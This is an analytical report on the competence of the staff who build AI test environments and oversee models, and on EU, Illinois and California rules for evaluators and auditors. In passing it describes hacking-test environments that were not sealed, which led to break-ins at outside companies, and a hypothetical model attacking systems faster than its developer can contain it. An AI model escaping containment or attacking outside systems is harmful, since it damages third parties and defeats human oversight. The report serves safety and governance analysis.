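Anthropic's certification covered the environments but not the competence of the reviewers. The company found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Clearer criteria will help if reviewers disagreed about what counts as a flaw, but less if they didn't recognise the flaw or were trying to clear a long queue.

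Anthropic could test whether reviewers miss flaws because of gaps in training or because of workload by mixing environments with known flaws into each reviewer's ordinary work, as some employers do with raters. A reviewer who misses one type of flaw needs training in it. If all reviewers miss more flaws as the queue grows, workload is the likelier cause. Anthropic has not said whether it measures this, how it selects reviewers, or how often they wrongly dismissed a warning.

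### The 150 engineers who changed jobs

Also in early April, Anthropic's security team began leading a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Anthropic had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because its new Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers and its staff were using large numbers of AI agents. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

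The move began more than three months before Anthropic discovered the break-ins that followed Irregular's configuration error, so it was not a response to them. Assuming steady growth, Anthropic had about 3,200 employees at the time, so the 150 engineers would be about 5% of the company.

Reassigning existing staff has advantages over hiring. The engineers already knew Anthropic's code, tools and colleagues, which an outside security specialist would have needed months to learn. Some had presumably built the services that now needed protecting. Halting new features also left the security staff with fewer changes to check.

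But a good product engineer isn't automatically qualified in security, and the tasks on Anthropic's list differ in how much damage a novice could do unnoticed. Mistakes in retiring an old internal service are fairly easy to catch, because any team that still needs it will complain within hours. Blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters is harder to judge, because nothing visibly breaks unless the rule blocks too much, so a rule that blocks too little appears to work. Tightening an isolated environment has the same problem. For both tasks, someone qualified would have to try to get out from the inside before accepting the work.

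Anthropic set what it called strict exit criteria, which each team had to meet before returning to its previous work, and most had met them by early summer. This was a sound precaution against teams declaring the job finished because they wanted to go back to building products. But the criteria governed when teams could leave, and a team can meet such criteria after one specialist has corrected everyone else's errors. Anthropic may have prepared and supervised the engineers well, but it has not published entry criteria or explained how it trained them, which changes they could make alone, or who reviewed those changes.

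The results are equally hard to judge. Anthropic lists better defences, including fewer accounts with standing access and closer monitoring of its machines, and says that its internal security did not contribute to the break-ins it disclosed in July. It also admits that the effort missed evaluations, above all those run by outside companies. The office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, since the company began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. This is a fair criticism of where Anthropic directed its effort, but weak evidence about the skill of the reassigned engineers, who could have done excellent work on the systems they were asked to protect.

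### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

Temporary reassignment can be dangerous when staff are qualified on similar but different equipment. On 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors and injuring 48. Several of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from the cruiser *Antietam*, which was out of service after running aground. The two ships had different steering controls, and the Navy found that the borrowed sailors had not received enough training to make up for the difference.

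The accident began when the destroyer's captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at once. He ordered the crew to give the speed control to a second sailor at the next station. They used a touch screen to do this and transferred the steering as well without realising it. The helmsman reported that he could no longer steer, although the rudder was working and the second sailor now controlled it. When the crew tried to slow down, they reduced power on only one of the two propeller shafts, which helped to turn the ship into the tanker's path. The ships collided about three minutes after the helmsman lost control of the steering.

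In its report on the collision (MAR-19/01, 2019), the NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the destroyer, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It also criticised the design of the touch screens and the decision to rearrange the controls while close to other ships. The sailors borrowed from the *Antietam* were therefore only part of the problem, and members of the destroyer's permanent crew did not understand the steering system well enough either.

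The lesson from this case that applies to Anthropic is that it is dangerous to accept a qualification from a similar job. An engineer who has spent years releasing product updates may find the tools used for security work familiar, just as a helmsman recognises a wheel and a throttle. But he needs to learn how the two systems differ, and he can't ask about differences he doesn't know exist. A short course on the differences, followed by a test on the new tools, would take much less time than full retraining.

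The comparison fails in other ways too. The destroyer's crew had about three minutes to understand a fault in crowded waters, whereas a software engineer can usually ask a colleague to review a change, try it on a few machines and reverse it. Anthropic's engineers stayed in their own company and worked with many of its existing systems. Above all, ten people died in the *McCain* accident, while no public evidence connects Anthropic's reassigned engineers with any incident. The comparison is a reason to ask how Anthropic prepared them, but it can't show that the preparation was inadequate.

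### Preparing a reserve before a crisis

Both the Navy and Anthropic moved people after the need had arisen. A reserve would train people for a second job before it arises and keep them in practice until they are called.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, proposed a civilian reserve of digital specialists for the American government, modelled on the military reserves. Members would keep their ordinary jobs and spend at least 38 days a year working for the government as advisers, instructors or developers. The commission mainly wanted to relieve a long-running shortage of technical skills, but the reserve could also supply people for an AI emergency, such as a model attacking outside systems faster than its developer can contain it.

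At eight hours a day, a reservist's 38 days come to 304 hours a year. A licensed reactor operator who works the minimum number of eight-hour shifts needed to stay in practice works 224. But the operator spends those hours doing the job he is licensed to do. A reservist who spends 38 days advising a department on software purchases will be no better at deciding whether to disconnect a model. The government would need to choose a few emergency tasks, write a standard for each, and use some of the days for exercises.

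A reserve would also draw on the people whom the AI companies need most in the same emergency. If a fault affects four developers at once, as the error in Irregular's tests did, each will want to keep its own security engineers, so many of the government's reservists could not come. Employees of an affected company would also have a conflict of interest if the government asked them to investigate it. Academics, retired engineers and specialists from banks or telecommunications firms would be easier to call up, but they would know less about the newest models and need more training beforehand.

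The other objection is that the training would become outdated. A reservist who practises once a year would spend the first days of a crisis catching up with new tools. Some duties change more slowly, such as preserving evidence, managing the list of people to notify, and checking from inside a network that it is sealed as intended. A reserve would be most reliable if it qualified people for these duties and left work on the model to the developer's own staff.

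A company can build a small reserve more easily than a government can. If Anthropic had each of 150 product engineers spend two days a quarter practising one security task under supervision, this would take 1,200 working days a year, equivalent to about five full-time engineers. The security team would have to provide the trainers, but it would then have a list of engineers for the next reassignment, showing each person's task and when they were last tested on it.

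## Legal and technical standards for the competence of AI staff

None of the main laws and standards for AI requires an employer to test whether a named engineer can set up a dangerous test safely. Several do include provisions on competence. Those in the European Union's AI Act cover people who use or oversee AI systems, and those in a European code of practice cover the teams that evaluate the most powerful models. New laws in Illinois and California cover the competence of outside auditors. Two voluntary standards, one international and one American, call for organisations to train their staff. In nearly every case the employer decides what competence means and how a worker shows it.

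### AI literacy in the EU

Article 4 of the AI Act has the widest reach. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and to deployers, which use AI systems in their work, such as a bank whose clerks use a chatbot. Since February 2025, both have had a duty concerning the "AI literacy" of their staff and of outsiders who operate AI systems on their behalf. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise the harm it can do.

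The EU weakened this duty with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, shows that employers previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

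AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), from a German learning platform, welcomes the change as pragmatic because the duty remains. This view has some merit, since a company with 10,000 employees could hardly prove that each had a sufficient level of something so loosely defined. But qualification is a decision about an individual, and the new text expressly releases employers from making that decision. An employer could probably comply by running a suitable course, even if some staff learned little from it.

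Article 4 requires employers to take account of what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect, but it does not require an examination, an assessor or a sign-off. National authorities enforce the duty, but the act sets no maximum fine for breaching it, so any penalty depends on national law. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives must adopt recommendations that draw on existing European competence frameworks. These may make the duty more concrete, though probably for general skills and not for hazardous tasks.

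### Overseers of high-risk systems

Articles 14 and 26 of the act are stricter and apply to fewer people. They concern high-risk AI systems, which include software for ranking job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in certain regulated products. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that a person can oversee it effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, which is closely related to the complacency that affected Uber's test drivers.

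Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Without authority, a recruiter who sees that the software is rejecting good applicants may be unable to act because her manager has told her to accept its ranking. OpenAI's on-call staff would not have come under Article 26, but their handling of the June 2026 alert also raised the question of who had the authority to stop the run.

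The act leaves employers to work out what competence is "necessary" for each system. It sets no test and no interval for requalification. National market surveillance authorities can inspect organisations and fine those that breach Article 26 up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A fine that large would matter to employers, but an inspector would have to argue that a particular overseer was not competent enough without a written standard to cite. That argument would be much easier to make after an accident.

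The act is more exact about systems that identify people from a distance by face or another physical trait. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Training all staff does not by itself satisfy this rule, because the rule governs how a particular task is done.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus postpones the duties for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment software, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postpones those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

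### Model evaluators under the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to covering the work of the engineer who builds test environments. It applies to models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies to the most capable models, which the act treats as a possible risk to society as a whole.

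Companies that sign this chapter agree to use evaluation teams that combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. A team testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would need people who understand language models and people who understand pathogens. The code gives examples of suitable backgrounds:

- a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience in research or engineering
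- having developed a published or widely used method of evaluating that risk
- three years' work in a directly relevant field

These are reasonable criteria for hiring. They would have helped Google's contract raters, some of whom had to judge answers about medicines without any medical knowledge. But they are credentials, which describe what someone has done before. A virologist with a doctorate may know which laboratory instructions are dangerous but never have isolated a computer network. Irregular's staff could have met all three criteria and still left the internet connection open.

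The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, who must know the risk well and have experience of testing models. A company may do without them if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it has searched early and failed to find anyone qualified. The second exception reflects how scarce such people are. It is also open to abuse, because a company that wants to avoid scrutiny could ask for qualifications that hardly anyone has.

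The European Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that breach them. A company that departs from the code of practice does not automatically break the law, but it must then show by other means that it complies. The AI Office judges the company and its evaluations but does not approve individual testers, whereas the American nuclear regulator approves individual reactor operators.

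### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation should manage its AI work. Clause 7.2, on competence, applies to everyone whose work affects how well the organisation's AI performs. The organisation must determine what competence those people need and ensure they have it, on the basis of education, training or experience. If someone lacks that competence, the organisation must act and then check whether the action worked. It must also keep documents as evidence.

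Much like the nuclear industry's method, the clause starts with an analysis of needs and ends with a check on results, but its middle step is weaker. Because the clause accepts education, training or experience, an employer could satisfy it either by treating an engineer's ten years of running office networks as evidence that she can isolate a hostile model, or by making her find three hidden faults first.

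A company can have an outside body certify that it follows the standard. If the company can't produce evidence of competence, the certifier records a failure, which the company must correct to gain or keep its certificate. The certifier mostly samples documents, so it will probably check whether the engineer has a training record but probably won't watch her work. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. The first break-in from Irregular's test environments happened a year later, but it is weak evidence against the standard because a contractor had built the environments. In 2025 the standards bodies added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers, including the competence of their auditors.

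NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. Organisations that follow it train their staff and partners in managing AI risk, so that they can carry out their duties. Partners include contractors such as Irregular. Under another provision, organisations define, assess and document how proficient operators and practitioners are with an AI system. This is closer to qualification than the ISO clause, because somebody has to assess the worker, but the framework sets no pass mark.

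### Auditors in Illinois

An auditor who checks whether a developer ran its safety tests properly needs many of the same skills as the engineer who set them up. Illinois became the first American state to require such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From January 2028, each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. California and New York also require frameworks, but their laws only require a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

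The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of the most advanced models. This condition applies to the firm, so a firm that had employed such experts in the past would seem to meet it even if it sent other people to do the audit. The report must list everyone who took part, and the lead auditor must sign it, so a regulator could at least identify them.

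Nobody examines the auditor beforehand. The developer chooses and pays the firm, but the fee must not depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. A developer that hires an incompetent auditor presumably breaks the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary of the act by Carahsoft, a technology supplier. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Most of the pressure on developers will probably come from having to publish the report, with redactions.

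The opinion article *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (James and Chase Malackowski, The Korea Times, 2026) argues that the act "describes a profession that does not exist". Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against written rules and can hire technical staff, but the Malackowskis think these firms will have difficulty fitting expertise in advanced models into an audit method that meets professional standards. The specialist laboratories have the expertise, but they test models and do not certify compliance. Many also have research ties to the developers, which the Malackowskis say the act forbids. This overstates the ban, which is on having a financial interest, and an unpaid research project may not be one.

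The Malackowskis run an AI assurance company and would benefit if a new profession appeared. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, made much the same complaint. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, it objected that there were no standard methods, no class of auditors with recognised credentials and no agreed rules of evidence. Because the two have different interests, the gap they both describe is probably real.

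The act contains no competence rule for developers' own staff, but a developer's framework could create one indirectly. The framework must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, and the developer must then comply with it. If a company promised in its framework that only engineers with a current sign-off would build test environments, the promise would become enforceable and the auditor would have to check it. Companies do not have to make such a promise, but an auditor could still criticise the absence of sign-offs, because the auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls.

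### Auditors in California

California, by contrast, has regulated auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Its registry law was enacted in September 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct an audit of whether an AI system's internal controls comply with state law unless they have registered with the state's Government Operations Agency. The registry will therefore open a year after the first Illinois audits, and an auditor who checks compliance only with the Illinois act would not need to join it.

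To register, an auditor lists any certifications it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. It does not take an exam. The agency must state publicly that registration is not an endorsement, so the registry will be more like a directory of auditors than a licensing scheme.

The law requires the people on an audit to "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" the audit needs, including any specialist expertise. A collective standard makes sense, because no single auditor is likely to understand network security, biology and corporate governance. However, it does not require the person who understands network security to be the one who inspects the network. The auditing firm decides this itself, although the agency may adopt further standards of competence, and has until 2029 to do so before the first registrations.

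California has a stronger sanction against bad auditors than Illinois. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may investigate. After giving written notice and a chance to correct the problem, it can remove an auditor from the registry, which bars the firm from selling these audits in the state. Licensed accountants instead follow their profession's rules on competence and independence, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

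The legislature relaxed the law's independence rules before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final text bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit, though people who leave a company must still wait 12 months before auditing it. In a field with so few experts, a long ban would have discouraged some from becoming auditors. But under the final text, an auditor may be lenient with a company she hopes to join the following month.

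Running the registry could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge fees to recover its reasonable costs. If the estimate still held and 50 registered auditors shared the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could afford but a small group of researchers could not.

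A companion law comes closer to accreditation. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the same agency must publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. It must consider whether an applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, and it can suspend an organisation whose conduct casts doubt on its competence. Developers do not have to use these organisations, but one that does may cite the audit if sued, although the audit will not settle the case. An earlier draft would have made courts presume that a developer with a certificate had taken reasonable care. That would have drawn many developers into the scheme, but also encouraged them to look for the most lenient certifier.

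### A proposal for accredited auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), published in January before either state had acted, sets out the most detailed plan for a profession of AI auditors. It calls for auditors with deep expertise in model evaluation, safety, security and governance, and suggests that organisations form consortia where none has all of it alone. It defines four levels of assurance, of which the first matches the best current practice and the third and fourth are not yet feasible. An auditor at the highest level would be able to rule out serious deception by the company, which takes much more skill than checking the documents the company chooses to hand over.

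The plan would show who is competent through an accreditation programme with tiered certificates and specialist endorsements. An endorsement in computer security would be fairly close to a task-specific qualification, depending on how candidates earned it. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American listed companies.

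Some contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and might gain business from the plan. The plan remains a proposal, and its accreditation scheme would cover auditors, not the staff of the companies they audit.

### Which rules reach one engineer

Suppose the engineer from the first section works in California, building environments for hacking tests at a developer that sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU code.

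Article 4 of the AI Act probably covers her as an employee who uses AI tools. It does not cover most of her work on test environments, because the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A supposedly sealed test that reaches a real company by accident does not seem to fit that definition. The code of practice does apply to her work, because companies that sign it agree to evaluate their models before release.

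| Text | Does it cover her work on test environments? | Does it demand a task-specific test? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Mostly not, if the work comes before release | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | No, only oversight of high-risk systems | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes, as a member of an evaluation team | No, it relies on credentials and experience |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, if her employer applies it to her team | Only if her employer chooses one |
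| NIST framework | Yes, if her employer follows it | It asks for an assessment but does not specify one |
| Illinois SB 315 | Indirectly, through the audit of internal controls | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, unless she joins a compliance audit | No |
| California SB 813 | Only if her employer seeks designation | The agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria |

An employer could comply with every text in the table by hiring someone with a doctorate, sending her on a course and filing the certificate, without anyone watching her check for an open connection. Federal rules, by contrast, would require the employer to evaluate her driving before she operated a forklift at work. Even the voluntary guidelines for test drivers of self-driving vehicles call for a practical demonstration.

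Moving to a contractor such as Irregular would change little. California's definition of an AI auditor covers firms that assess models for other companies, but the duty to register applies only to audits of compliance with state law, not to tests of how well a model can hack. If the developer relied on the contractor's work to meet the code's requirements for outside evaluators, those requirements would apply, and they again concern expertise and experience.

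### Whether the law should require certification

The best argument for detailed rules is that the people at risk cannot protect themselves. The companies whose systems Irregular's tests broke into had no contract with Irregular or its customers and could not ask who had set up the tests.

Competition strengthens the argument for a common legal rule. A firm that qualifies everyone before they work alone can grow only as fast as its trainers allow, while a rival that skips this step can grow faster and may never have a visible accident. A common rule removes that advantage. It also helps an engineer who wants to delay a test until a colleague has checked it, because she can tell her manager that the law requires the check.

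Critics of mandatory certification reply that the work changes too fast for any rule to keep up. The earlier version of California's registry bill had a start date of January 2027 and the final one starts in 2029, and an engineer's tools may change completely in that time. The criticism would be fair if a law named particular software or a fixed syllabus. A rule could instead name the result, such as an environment from which no outside address is reachable, and leave the employer to write the test. Brundage and colleagues say audit findings can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that they lapse when the facts behind them change. The sign-off under a staff rule could likewise lapse whenever the isolation software changed.

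There is more evidence for the second objection, that certificates become a formality. The operators at Three Mile Island had passed their licensing examinations, and Uber's records showed that its test driver had completed her training. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that AI audits could become "a checkbox exercise". A practical test with hidden faults is harder to reduce to paperwork than a course or a degree, but only if candidates sometimes fail. A regulator could ask each employer for its failure rate. If a company had tested 200 engineers and passed them all, an inspector would have good reason to observe the next test.

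The most serious objection to introducing standards quickly is the shortage of qualified people. Those who could write the standards and assess candidates are already building tests, answering alerts or training recruits. If a law required certificates before there were enough assessors, companies would have to stop testing models or accept certificates from people who knew too little to issue them. Stopping the tests could be the worse outcome, since developers use them to decide which safeguards a model needs.

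The shortage of specialists may be easier for auditors to manage if audits are staggered, which is possible because the Illinois act does not set a common date for the reports. If the act applies to ten developers and each audit takes eight specialists three months, running all the audits at once would require 80 specialists, but 20 could do them all over a year. The larger difficulty is that these 20 people must be independent of the companies they audit, which are also the employers most eager to hire them.

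The number of developers' staff who need certificates depends on how many tasks the law covers. Requiring a licence for everyone who works on AI would cover thousands of people at Anthropic alone, most of whom could do little harm through a mistake. A rule for those who isolate dangerous tests or decide whether to stop one might cover a few dozen people at each company. A regulator could start with those tasks and give experienced staff provisional status for a year while the first assessors qualify. Nobody has tried this with AI staff, so its cost and effect on safety are unknown.
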